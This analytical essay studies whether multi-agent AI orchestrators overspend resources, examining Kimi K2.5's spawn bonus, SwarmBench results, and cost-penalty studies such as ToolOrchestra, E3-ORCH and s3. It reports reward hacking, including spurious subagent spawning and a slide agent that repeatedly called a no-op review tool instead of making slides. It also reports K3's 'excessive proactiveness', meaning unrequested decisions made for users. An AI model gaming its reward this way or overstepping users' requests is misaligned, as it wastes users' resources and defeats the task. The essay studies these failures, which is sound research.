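When training did not penalize the use of subagents, their use rose in some runs, held steady in others and fell to zero in ParaVT. Kimi K2.5's developers wanted an orchestrator that would reliably run many subagents at once, so they rewarded it for starting them during part of its training. This makes the model a good case for asking whether an orchestrator spawns many subagents because it is pursuing the task or because it was rewarded for spawning.

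### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

Besides ordinary tools such as web search, the orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a role and another that gives the subagent a task. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model.

At each step, the orchestrator either calls a tool itself or starts a group of parallel subagents. Training treats the subagents' results like the contents of a web page. *Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for training only the orchestrator. First, it is hard to know which subagents to reinforce, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each one did. Second, training all the agents together would be less stable.

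Each attempt earns a reward with three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{spawn}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{finish}}$$

*R*<sub>task</sub> measures how good the final answer is, *R*<sub>spawn</sub> is a bonus for starting subagents, and *R*<sub>finish</sub> is the share of subagents that complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two bonuses count. Moonshot AI, the developer, reduces both weights to zero during training, so that only *R*<sub>task</sub> counts by the end. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page from the company, says the early bonuses "force the habit" of working in parallel.

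The developers don't disclose how they calculate the spawn bonus. They call it an instantiation reward, which suggests that the orchestrator earns it for starting subagents, even if they sit idle. Zhang instead describes it as a reward for finishing faster than the orchestrator would by working in sequence, which idle subagents wouldn't earn. The developers' wording is the better guide, because it fits their worry that the orchestrator would start subagents just to collect the bonus.

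### Serial collapse

The spawn bonus is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to work alone instead of spawning subagents. The developers call this a local optimum, meaning that any small change makes results worse, even though a larger one would improve them.

Suppose that working alone solves 50 per cent of tasks, clumsy delegation solves 30 per cent and skilled delegation would solve 80 per cent. The orchestrator's early attempts at delegation are clumsy, so training on success discourages delegation before the orchestrator becomes good at it. A spawn bonus worth 0.3 raises the average reward for clumsy delegation to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising. Once its delegation solves 80 per cent of tasks, delegating earns more than working alone even without the bonus.

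If training on success pushed orchestrators toward more subagents by default, the developers would have needed to restrain spawning rather than reward it. Serial collapse therefore counts against a general tendency to over-acquire. It counts much less against the weak prediction, because in the example the orchestrator never learns that subagents help.

Serial collapse is easy to explain if spending follows the reward and the training setup, because weak subagents discourage delegation and K2.5's orchestrator began with small ones. If spending an allowance isn't acquisition, serial collapse is hardly evidence about acquisition, because it doesn't show whether the orchestrator would keep resources or seek more.

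Two other groups trained orchestrators without a spawn bonus, but they also relied on something besides the reward for success to get delegation started. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on examples of delegation, and Gandhi and colleagues wrote prompts that encouraged it.

### Spurious parallelism

Rewarding the orchestrator for spawning subagents creates the opposite problem. In spurious parallelism, the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully, because each one adds to the spawn bonus. The developers added the finish rate to prevent this, since a subagent with a meaningless or impossible subtask is less likely to complete it.

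The finish rate can prevent only some of this waste. Suppose the spawn bonus and the finish rate each have a weight of 0.2, and the spawn bonus grows evenly with the number of subagents until it reaches 1 at twenty. If the question requires looking up ten cities' charges, ten subagents that each look up one city earn a total reward of 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. Adding ten subagents with impossible subtasks doubles the spawn bonus but halves the finish rate, so the total stays at 1.3. Adding ten that each look up the capital of France instead raises the total to 1.4, because all twenty finish. These numbers are invented, but the weakness exists whenever the spawn bonus grows with the number of subagents. Something similar happened when Gandhi and colleagues gave a reward for each successful subagent.

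Spurious parallelism, like the runaway spawning in that experiment, exploits a reward for spawning subagents. It therefore fits the view that orchestrators spend resources according to what the reward favors, and it is poor evidence of instrumental convergence. Defenders of the over-acquisition view can still point out that the orchestrator showed no reluctance to waste resources. That matters to an operator who relies on a model's restraint, but a model can lack restraint without having any tendency to accumulate resources.

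### An agent that reviewed slides it never made

The same kind of reward hacking can occur without subagents. Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a small language model to research a topic and build a slide deck. The agent had 14 tools and at most 35 turns. The reward for each turn was the change in the deck's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Successfully finishing the deck earned 0.1.

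One of the tools reviewed the deck without changing it and always returned success, even when there were no slides. After 200 training steps, the agent completed 46 of 48 decks, with an average quality of 0.724 out of 1. By step 300, it took two productive actions and then called the review tool on the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called the tool on all 35 turns and made no slides, for a total reward of 0.35.

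The extra calls did nothing for the task, but each earned a small reward, so the call count alone could wrongly suggest that the agent had learned to use its whole allowance. The agent would have earned more by making decks like those from step 200. A typical one would have scored about 1.0 under the same rule, including 0.72 for quality, 0.1 for finishing and about 0.2 in small bonuses. The agent had settled into a local optimum, partly because more productive tools could fail. During training, a call that failed to execute scored −1 and unreadable output scored −2, so the review tool was the safe choice. In ParaVT, where calling a subagent risked a format error, similar pressure probably helped reduce calls to zero.

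Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the lack of a KL penalty and the use of only two attempts per prompt. With two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the difference in their rewards. A bonus of 0.01 can therefore affect training as much as a large improvement in the slides.

The effect of phasing out a spawn bonus depends on whether training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight attempts all solve a task, four with three subagents each and four with thirty, and the larger teams earn a bonus *b*. If training divides by the standard deviation, the larger teams get an advantage of 1 and the smaller ones −1, whatever the value of *b*. Cutting the bonus from 0.1 to 0.001 would then change almost nothing, and the pressure to spawn would disappear only when the bonus was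 practically zero. The training formula in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are *b*/2 and −*b*/2, and reducing the bonus weakens the pressure in proportion.

### Why parallelism rose during training

As K2.5's orchestrator trained, its accuracy rose smoothly and its level of parallelism gradually rose too. One might conclude that the pursuit of success led it to start more subagents, but several features of the training pushed in the same direction:

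- The bonuses rewarded parallel work directly, at least early on.
- The developers limited critical steps instead of total steps, so running subtasks in parallel saved budget.
- They built training tasks that were hard to complete in sequence within fixed limits on reasoning steps and tool calls. These included searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large-scale downloads.

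The task prompts didn't tell the model to work in parallel. However, the delegation tool's description in the published evaluation settings says to start several agents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance". If the developers used the same description in training, the orchestrator was also following that instruction.

The choice of tasks makes the rising curve especially weak evidence of overspending. If one agent can't finish a job within its limits, additional subagents are necessary. To find overspending, the developers would have needed to count the subagents the orchestrator started on tasks that one agent could easily handle.

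Zhang notes that the developers haven't disclosed how quickly they reduced the bonuses. It is therefore unclear whether parallelism kept rising after the bonuses ended. A continued rise would be better evidence that success was driving it, although the limit on critical steps and the choice of tasks would still favour parallel work.

*Kimi K2.5* also includes no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what changes, for either failure. Training without the spawn bonus would show whether the orchestrator stops delegating, and training with the bonus but without the finish rate would show whether it fills its runs with pointless subagents. The paper describes both failures but doesn't report how often they occurred or how many subagents were involved. Other groups have measured similar failures, in ParaVT and in the experiment that rewarded each successful subagent,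 so both are plausible, but K2.5 doesn't show how strong either would have been without the developers' countermeasures.

### What a limit on critical steps leaves free

Moonshot AI presents critical steps as a way to make the orchestrator improve the whole process instead of blindly splitting tasks. But a parallel subagent adds no critical steps unless it runs longer than all the others, and even when run lengths vary, extra subagents add very few. Suppose each takes between 1 and 15 steps, with every length equally likely. The longest of ten takes 14.1 steps on average, and the longest of a hundred takes 15.0. The ninety additional subagents add about 720 steps of total work but less than one critical step.

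A limit on critical steps can even encourage extra work. Suppose a subagent needs three steps to get started and one step for each document it reads. One subagent reading 40 documents takes 43 steps. Forty subagents reading one document each take 160 steps in total, but only four critical steps if they run in parallel. Under a limit of 20 critical steps, the single subagent would fail. The extra work would then not count as overspending, since leaving it out would lower the chance of success. But this would be true only because the developers had chosen to limit delay.

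The published evaluation doesn't report total work either. On BrowseComp, K2.5 answered 60.6 per cent of questions as a single agent and 78.4 per cent with subagents. But a single K2.5 that discarded its history whenever its context grew too long answered 74.9 per cent, so most of the improvement was available without subagents. The developers report that K2.5 with subagents used substantially fewer critical steps than this single agent, but without a figure for total work, the comparison can't show how much extra work the remaining 3.5 percentage points took. Moonshot AI tells users that a task with subagents typically uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

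Gains on other benchmarks were 6.3 points on WideSearch, where agents fill in large tables from the web, and 16.7 points on an internal benchmark that the developers designed to reward parallel work. These results show that subagents can be useful to K2.5, but not that K2.5 starts only as many as it needs.

### Whether the habit outlasts the bonus

Phasing out a bonus for spawning subagents removes an incentive to spawn them but doesn't add a penalty for doing so. On hard tasks, training may still discourage useless subagents, because attempts that use them may fail more often. On easy tasks, where small and large teams both always succeed, teams of either size earn the same reward once the bonus is gone, so a spawning habit formed under the bonus can persist.

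K2.5's training formula penalizes the model for differing from the recent version that produced the attempts, whereas some KL penalties hold a model near its starting point. K2.5's penalty therefore slows further change without undoing what the orchestrator has already learned. Updates on other tasks could still push the orchestrator to use fewer subagents, as could a separate reward for using fewer tokens, though the developers don't say whether they applied that reward when training with subagents.

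Zhang argues that a trained orchestrator can exploit any bonus strong enough to get spawning started. Reducing the bonus soon enough limits that exploitation, but Zhang found no published method that bases the timing on measured progress. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the bonus ends too early, and it has more time to learn wasteful spawning if the bonus ends too late.

### K2.5 in SwarmBench

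The best outside evidence about K2.5's habits comes from *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks. Every orchestrator used the same software and could choose subagents from the same pool of six models. *SwarmBench* measured a "parallelism rate", the average number of subagents running at once while at least one was active, and a "parallelism gain", the combined time of all model and tool calls divided by the run's actual duration.

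K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten orchestrators in average accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate parallelism rate. The table also includes Qwen3.5-397B, which had a high parallelism rate, and GPT-5.4, the most accurate orchestrator.

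| Orchestrator | Parallelism | Average score | Batch download | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Neither measure highest | 50.5 | 87.8 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rate slightly below K2.5's | 43.5 | 61.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | High rate | 40.6 | 67.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate rate, highest gain | 38.6 | 55.9 | 29.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Highest rate | 32.8 | 36.5 | 12.1 |

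K2.5 did badly on two kinds of work for which its developers had trained it to use subagents. In its developers' evaluation, it scored 79.0 on WideSearch with copies of itself as subagents. On 50 SwarmBench tasks based on WideSearch, it scored 12.1 by the same measure of correct table entries. The subagents in SwarmBench were cheaper models, but the other orchestrators had the same ones and most did much better. K2.5 evidently kept working in parallel in unfamiliar software, but lost most of the benefit that this had brought in its developers' evaluation. It did better at finding the causes of software failures and at a treasure hunt, coming second on both.

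Gao and colleagues conclude that saving time depends on how well the orchestrator organises parallel work, including whether it avoids repeated work and unnecessary waiting. But the gap between the two measures doesn't prove that K2.5 wasted subagents. An orchestrator that keeps ten subagents busy for 40 seconds and then works alone for 80 has a rate of 10 and a gain of (400 + 80)/120 = 4. One that keeps five busy for 110 seconds and works alone for 10 has a rate of 5 and a gain of about 4.7. So an orchestrator that spends longer working alone can have a higher rate and a lower gain even if all its subagents are useful. Ten subagents that repeat one another's work, however, would raise both measures.

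SwarmBench also forbids orchestrators from using tools or answering alone, and it hides part of the task from them, so it can't show whether K2.5 would delegate a job it could do itself. It also can't separate the effect of the spawn bonus from the rest of K2.5's training, because no version trained without the bonus was tested. Qwen3.5's high rate is another reason for caution, since SwarmBench doesn't report whether Qwen3.5's developers rewarded spawning. K2.5's results are consistent with a spawning habit that outlasted the bonus, but they don't establish it.

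The costs in SwarmBench are easier to relate to overspending. On mathematics and batch downloads, orchestrators with higher costs generally did better. On five other tasks, including wide search, higher costs didn't reliably come with higher accuracy, and some cheaper runs came close to the best results. A small Qwen model often cost more than a much larger Qwen model and did worse. A weak orchestrator can therefore spend a lot without any attraction to resources, because it may need more exchanges and repeat more work.

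Some of the spending on teams was clearly useful. Gao and colleagues let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 keep revising its work until it had spent as much as a team led by the same model. Revision raised the single agent's score on writing long texts from 26.2 to 31.3, but the team scored 40.5. The team also did better on wide search and on questions about many documents, but not on finding the causes of software failures. The team could also use five other models, so its advantage may come partly from their different abilities.

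### What changed in K2.6 and K3

The product's limits rose with K2.6, but Moonshot AI describes no change in how it rewards spawning. According to its help page, K2.6 learned to work in teams through the same parallel-agent training, which rewards the same combination of final quality, parallel work and completed subtasks. The higher cap on subagents therefore isn't evidence that training made the orchestrator seek more of them.

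K3 now runs the product. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't mention a spawn bonus or describe how the model learned to delegate. The abstract of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but doesn't mention rewards for parallel work. Neither shows whether Moonshot AI kept, changed or dropped the bonus.

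The launch post lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. Moonshot AI says K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request, and attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. This is a reason to test whether K3 also starts unnecessary subagents, though Moonshot AI doesn't report that it does.

Moonshot AI's published examples vary in how many subagents they use relative to the number of items in the task. K3 used just over 20 subagents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. For an earlier request to find the three leading creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, the help page describes 300 subagents, which is the product's limit. Elsewhere, the same page describes 100 subagents for this kind of request, one for each niche. The company reports no comparison of the two team sizes, so it is unclear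 whether the additional 200 improved the result.

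## What cost penalties and efficiency rewards reveal

K2.5's developers rewarded their orchestrator for starting subagents. Other developers instead reduce the reward for using tokens, money or time. If resource use then falls and the success rate doesn't, some of the earlier use was unnecessary. In the clearest case, researchers trained one orchestrator with a cost penalty and another without. The one trained without the penalty used 24 to 82 per cent more tokens and solved slightly fewer tasks.

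### An orchestrator that pays for the models it calls

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model Qwen3-8B to solve tasks by calling tools and other models. The tools include web search, local document search and a code interpreter, and the models range from small mathematics specialists to GPT-5. Calling a model is much like starting a subagent, because the called model works on part of the problem and returns an answer.

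For each attempt, Su and colleagues record whether it solved the task, its cost in dollars, its duration and the number of calls to each tool. They rescale each quantity across the attempts at the same task, so that the cheapest attempt scores 1 for cost and the most expensive scores 0. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \sum_k p_k\, m_k & \text{if the attempt solves the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

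where the *m* are the rescaled quantities and each weight *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the user cares about that quantity. A language model wrote pairs of user instructions and matching weights for training. Su and colleagues also varied the prices and the available tools from one training example to the next. They trained on group-relative advantages and skipped groups whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.1.

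Because of the rescaling, if the attempts differ only in cost, the gap between one cent and two counts as much as the gap between one dollar and two. When every attempt at a task succeeds, Su and colleagues set the success term to zero, so training compares the attempts only on cost, time and tool preferences. The penalty therefore gives a training signal on such tasks, where an outcome reward gives none.

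A weight on a tool also rewards the orchestrator for calling that tool more often. In one published example, a company employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services. The weights are 1 for local search and two open models, and 0 for everything else, including cost and time. If the orchestrator succeeds, it earns more reward the more it calls those three, much as K2.5 earned more by starting subagents. So the training both penalized and rewarded spending.

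The table compares the trained orchestrator with models that only had instructions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions, FRAMES has questions that require several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench has customer-service tasks. Cost and time are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES.

| Orchestrator | Can call | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
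| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Tools and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 | Tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | Tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |

Training cut Qwen3-8B's costs by two thirds while its scores rose by 6.5 to 7.9 points, so the untrained model had been spending far more than it needed to. The savings came mainly from choosing cheaper tools. Total calls per task fell from 12.0 to 8.2, while calls to GPT-5 fell from 6.0 to 1.6 and calls to local search rose from 0.8 to 1.8.

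Untrained orchestrators relied heavily on one or two models even when told to get the best results at the lowest cost. In a pilot on 300 HLE questions, Qwen3-8B delegated to GPT-5 in 73 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 chose itself or its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, in 98 per cent. In the main comparison, GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini 5.6 times per task and scored 14 points lower on HLE than when it had only basic tools. Qwen3-8B therefore relied too much on an expensive model and GPT-5 too much on a cheap one, which looks more like a set of habits than a general tendency to seek resources.

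Su and colleagues didn't train a version without the cost and time terms. Some training examples may have given cost a weight of zero, as the example with confidential files does, but the paper doesn't report spending by weight. The savings may therefore come partly from learning which model is good at what. That would reduce wasted calls even if only success were rewarded.

### The same orchestrator with and without a price

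Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) did make this comparison in *E3-ORCH*. Their orchestrator, based on Qwen2.5-7B, sets an intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks and assigns each to one of two executors, which are subagents that don't learn. Tokens from one executor cost twice as much as tokens from the other. During training, both executors were the same model, but the expensive one had a context window twice as long.

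Training goes back to a decision within an attempt, makes it again and reruns everything that follows. The alternatives share the same history, so their costs are directly comparable:

$$R_{\text{cost}} = \frac{\text{mean cost of the alternatives} - \text{cost of this decision}}{\text{standard deviation of those costs}}$$

This largely meets Zhang's condition that, to judge a spawning decision, runs should cover different choices from the same point. The final advantage weights success at 1 and cost at 0.1.

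The table shows average scores and executor tokens per task, with tokens weighted by price. In the last row, the orchestrator still has the cost reward but no intermediate goals, so it has to plan the whole task at once. That row's figures are derived from the changes that Liu and colleagues report.

| Version | Maths | Tokens | Household and shopping | Tokens | Research | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
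| Full method | 52.3 | 6,200 | 66.5 | 3,300 | 14.2 | 10,400 |
| No cost reward | 50.6 | 11,300 | 65.1 | 5,700 | 13.5 | 12,900 |
| No intermediate goals | 46.3 | 8,500 | 60.7 | 6,100 | 10.3 | 13,200 |

The version without a cost reward overspent by the definition used here, because another policy with the same tools did at least as well with far fewer tokens. It overspent even though its planning prompt asked for the smallest set of subtasks and the cheapest model capable of each. Adding a cost reward reduced spending that this instruction had not eliminated.

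The comparison doesn't show whether token use rose during training without the penalty, because Liu and colleagues don't report how many tokens the orchestrator used before training. It may have learned to use more, as the weak prediction implies, or it may have kept the starting model's habits, which the penalty would have reduced. The reported margins of error cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so the small differences in score could also be due to chance.

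In the last row, the orchestrator used 27 to 85 per cent more tokens without intermediate goals, even though it was still penalized for token use. Poor planning can evidently waste as many tokens as the lack of a penalty, so high spending alone doesn't show that a model had no incentive to save.

The price pushed the orchestrator toward the cheap executor on only some tasks. During training, the cheap executor's share of calls rose from 59 to 75 per cent on mathematics problems and from 62 to 77 per cent on the GAIA research questions. On household tasks it fell from 55 to 32 per cent, probably because the more expensive executor's longer context was worth the price.

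Liu and colleagues also tested Puppeteer, an earlier method that trains a central orchestrator to choose which agent acts next. With the same base model and executors, Puppeteer scored 14.3 per cent on GAIA, compared with 20.5 per cent for their own method. They didn't vary the cost penalty when training Puppeteer, so the comparison provides little evidence about the penalty's effect.

### Why a tiny penalty can have a large effect

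The small model of independent subagents predicted a sharp difference between no penalty and even a very small one. The group-relative advantage is another reason to expect this. Suppose four attempts all solve a task, three with three subagents each and one with thirty. With a penalty of 0.01 per subagent, the rewards are 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.70. Their mean is 0.9025 and their standard deviation is about 0.117, so each three-subagent attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and the thirty-subagent attempt gets −1.73. As with the spawn bonus, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.0001 per subagent gives the same advantages.

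The size of the penalty matters again once an attempt fails. In the lower half of the table, one of the small attempts fails and earns 0, and the penalty applies only to successful attempts.

| Outcomes | Penalty per subagent | Advantage, success with 3 | Advantage, success with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four succeed | 0.01 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All four succeed | 0.0001 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| One small attempt fails | 0.01 | +0.78 | +0.10 |
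| One small attempt fails | 0.0001 | +0.58 | +0.57 |

A tiny penalty can remove waste on tasks that the orchestrator always solves, while hardly affecting training on tasks that it sometimes fails. If an orchestrator trained with such a penalty still used thirty subagents where three were enough, a weak incentive would be a poor explanation.

Developers can weaken this effect, sometimes unintentionally. K2.5's training formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small penalty would have only a small effect. The filter used by Su and colleagues would keep the group with the 0.01 penalty, which has a standard deviation just above 0.1, and discard the group with the smaller penalty. Under their own reward, a similar group would pass the filter only if cost had a weight of at least 0.23, assuming nothing else varied. Liu and colleagues rescale cost separately and then multiply it by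 0.1, so their penalty stays weak even when every attempt succeeds.

### When a penalty removes useful calls

The same arithmetic can make an orchestrator use too few subagents. In the small model, five subagents solve a task 83 per cent of the time and ten solve it 97 per cent of the time. Suppose each group contains four attempts with five subagents and four with ten. Without a penalty, the average advantage is 0.37 higher for the attempts with ten. With a tiny penalty, in the 43 per cent of groups where all eight attempts succeed, those with five subagents receive an advantage of +1 and those with ten receive −1. Averaged over all groups, the advantage is then 0.48 higher for the attempts with five.

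Training on these groups would favour the smaller team and lower the success rate by 14 percentage points, however small the penalty. If training didn't divide by the standard deviation, the penalty would have to reach nearly 0.03 per subagent to have this effect. This calculation assumes independent subagents and an even mix of team sizes. No published study seems to have tested it on an orchestrator.

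Reports disagree about whether OTC, a method that penalises tool calls during training, lowers accuracy. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes it as minimising redundant calls without sacrificing correctness. *AdaTIR* (2026) found that OTC consistently lowered accuracy, by 14.2 per cent in one case, when used to train a small model that could make only one call per question. *AdaTIR*'s own method, which takes the difficulty of the question into account, cut calls by 44.4 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, or about two questions out of thirty. Both accounts of OTC may be right, since a penalty that is harmless for one model can lead a weaker one to skip calls it needs.

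A penalty also needs a standard for how much is too much. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the fewest calls in any successful attempt at the same task:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = e^{-\alpha\,|N - N_{\min}|}$$

*N* is the number of calls and α sets how harsh the penalty is. The method lowers the minimum whenever a later attempt succeeds with fewer calls. If the model once guesses correctly without searching, the minimum becomes zero, and every later search on that question reduces the efficiency reward. The method therefore discourages searches that make success more reliable.

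*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) addresses the related problem that a useful call can fail and need repeating. It penalises each wasted call but keeps the penalty low enough that a retry with a realistic chance of success is still worthwhile. Its proof assumes that extra information never makes a correct answer less likely, which isn't always true for orchestrators that have to choose between conflicting reports.

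K2.5's developers saw that models trained under rigid token budgets often kept cutting their reasoning short when they later had more tokens available for hard problems, which the developers call length overfitting. In a test of over-acquisition, an orchestrator that leaves a large allowance unused may therefore just have learned to stop early.

The remedy in *Kimi K2.5* is a training method called Toggle. In one phase, for problems the model already solves often enough, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget. In the next phase, the model can use the full token limit. The budget for each problem comes from a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers at the start of training, so a single lucky short answer affects it less than if the budget were the minimum length.

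Toggle reduced the output of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25 to 30 per cent with almost no loss of performance. Much of the removed text was repeated checking and mechanical calculation. This resembles Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips, except that mild pressure was enough to remove it. However, the test involved one model's reasoning, not an orchestrator's use of subagents.

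### Charging only the teams that succeed

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, put a price on tokens in a swarm without an orchestrator. Four copies of a small model work at the same time and can send one another messages. The experimenters set the team size, so the agents can only choose how many tokens to generate. The team's reward is

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,u)$$

where *S* is 1 if any agent solves the task and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. Failed teams pay nothing, because charging them would reward a struggling team for giving up early. The most expensive success still earns 0.75, so it always beats a failure.

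In one task, each agent receives a private number and the team has to return all four in order. In the other, the agents search a maze of 391 rooms for the exit. The share of the allowance in the table is estimated by dividing the success rate by the paper's measure of token efficiency.

| Task and training | Success, start | Success, end | Share of allowance, start | Share of allowance, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
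| Numbers, shared reward | 3% | 93% | 33% | 3% |
| Numbers, individual rewards | 3% | 9% | 34% | 77% |
| Maze, shared reward | 84% | 89% | 53% | 50% |

With a shared reward, the teams sorting numbers cut their use from about a third of their allowance to about 3 per cent. By the end, most agents announced their number once and sent nothing else. In the maze, the same penalty hardly changed token use. This would be expected if the exploration was mostly necessary, but the demonstrations these agents had learned from may also explain it.

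The second row shows a weakness of penalizing token use only when an agent succeeds. These agents had the same token penalty, but each earned a reward only when its own answer was right. Many stopped sharing their numbers, so they seldom succeeded and the penalty seldom applied. Their token use more than doubled. If this result carries over to orchestrators, a penalty of this kind will limit resource use on tasks they can solve but do little to curb long attempts at tasks they can't.

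All the reported runs penalized token use, so the study doesn't separate the effects of the penalty from those of learning the task. A team that knows how to share numbers needs few tokens anyway. The penalty could still have contributed a lot, even if it had been much smaller. At a success rate of 93 per cent, all eight teams in a group succeed about 57 per cent of the time if their results are independent. In those groups, only token use affects the advantages.

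### Spending that the price doesn't count

A penalty on one resource can lead a system to use more of another that the penalty doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues penalize only the tokens that executors write, not the orchestrator's own tokens. An executor can therefore read a long document or run many searches without adding to the penalty, as long as it writes a short answer. The trained system finished tasks faster than the other methods, so it probably didn't save tokens by causing long delays. Finding out whether reading or searching increased would require a comparison with a version without the penalty.

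In the swarm, Jha and colleagues penalize agents for the tokens they generate, but not for the messages they receive. Sending a message to fifteen teammates therefore carries the same penalty as sending it to one, although fifteen agents must read it. If each of sixteen agents sends its number to everyone, the team is penalized for writing 16 messages, while the agents receive 240. The trained agents came to prefer messages to the whole team. The design of the penalty may have encouraged this, but messaging everyone is also the obvious way to share a number, and the prompt included an example of it.

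Su and colleagues penalize spending both money and time, which leaves fewer costs unpenalized. Under their method, the orchestrator ran more local searches because it replaced expensive calls with cheap ones, as they intended. But an evaluator who counted only searches would conclude that training had made the model spend more.

### Whether thrift survives new prices and new tasks

Su and colleagues also tested their orchestrator with another provider's price list, which they had not used in training. Its average cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents with almost no change in scores, while the other orchestrators' costs fell by less than 10 per cent. Su and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, but the trained orchestrator also calls GPT-5 less often than any of the others. If GPT-5 cost the same on both lists and other models were cheaper on the new one, the trained orchestrator's average cost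 could have fallen by a larger percentage without any change in its behaviour. The paper doesn't report how many calls it made to each model under the new prices, which would show whether it had adapted.

Replacing the models had a larger effect. With models not used in training, the trained orchestrator cost 34.8 cents per question and untrained Qwen3-8B cost 37.9. Training had saved two thirds of the cost with the familiar models, but only 8 per cent with the new ones. The money wasn't necessarily wasted, though, because the trained orchestrator reached 73.8 per cent accuracy on FRAMES, against 34.9 for Qwen3-8B.

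Liu and colleagues added a third, stronger executor whose tokens cost three times as much as the cheapest one's. Average scores rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. Token costs rose by about 9 per cent on mathematics, fell slightly on household and shopping tasks and stayed the same on research. An orchestrator that always chose the strongest executor would have cost much more. MasRouter, a method that learns which model to use for each role, did worse with the larger pool of executors and still cost more than Liu and colleagues' orchestrator.

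Toggle provides the best evidence that a model trained to save tokens can also save them on tasks outside its training. After training only on mathematics and programming, the model also wrote shorter answers to science and general-knowledge questions, with only marginal losses in performance. But the resource was tokens in every case, and none of these studies tests whether a model that has learned to save tokens also starts fewer subagents or asks for a smaller allowance.

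### Where the unnecessary spending came from

If an orchestrator can spend less without succeeding less often, some of its spending was unnecessary, but that can have several causes, including imitation. When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,000 runs by a stronger orchestrator, its accuracy on GAIA rose from 57.0 to 68.5 per cent and its average cost from 0.36 to 0.68 dollars per task. It made 56 per cent more attempts. Each additional correct answer cost about 2.80 dollars, more than four times the average cost of a correct answer before fine-tuning. The model evidently learned to work longer from the examples, without any reward for success.

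Ruan and colleagues also reduced costs without retraining. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 records of an orchestrator's runs, including scores and costs, and had it rewrite the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds. The average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57, and accuracy rose from 72.1 to 75.2 per cent, a gain of five questions out of 165. General instructions to save money had done little in the pilot by Su and colleagues, so instructions based on spending records may work better. Since only the instructions changed, some of the original spending depended on how they were worded.

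The reward itself can also create slack. *Synthesize and Reward* adds a penalty to offset the extra calls that its reward for matching reference steps encourages:

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, n - B)}{B}$$

Here *n* is the number of calls, *B* is a budget based on the reference solution and α sets the size of the penalty. With a budget of ten calls and α at 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 for fifteen calls and zero for ten or fewer. A fall in calls under this rule would show that the penalty had cancelled an incentive the researchers had created themselves.

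Tool use can fall without an explicit cost penalty. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that a model trained to answer questions with image tools went from 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12, and attributes the drop to reinforcement learning implicitly penalising superfluous calls. An experimenter who had also added a small cost penalty might have credited the penalty with the whole decline.

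Lower spending under a cost penalty isn't evidence against instrumental convergence either. Omohundro's original argument includes a drive to use resources efficiently, and an agent that pursues resources only as a means to other goals should use fewer of them when their use is penalised. All three views therefore predict lower spending under a penalty. They differ on what happens when the penalty ends, and the published comparisons provide little evidence about that.

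| System | What the system paid for | Comparison without the price | Test with changed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Money and time | Only with the untrained model | Yes, without a count of calls |
| Liu and colleagues | Executors' output tokens | Yes, trained separately | New executors at new prices |
| Jha and colleagues | Generated tokens, if the team succeeded | No | No |
| Ruan and colleagues | Money, in feedback on the prompt | Yes, with the original prompt | No |
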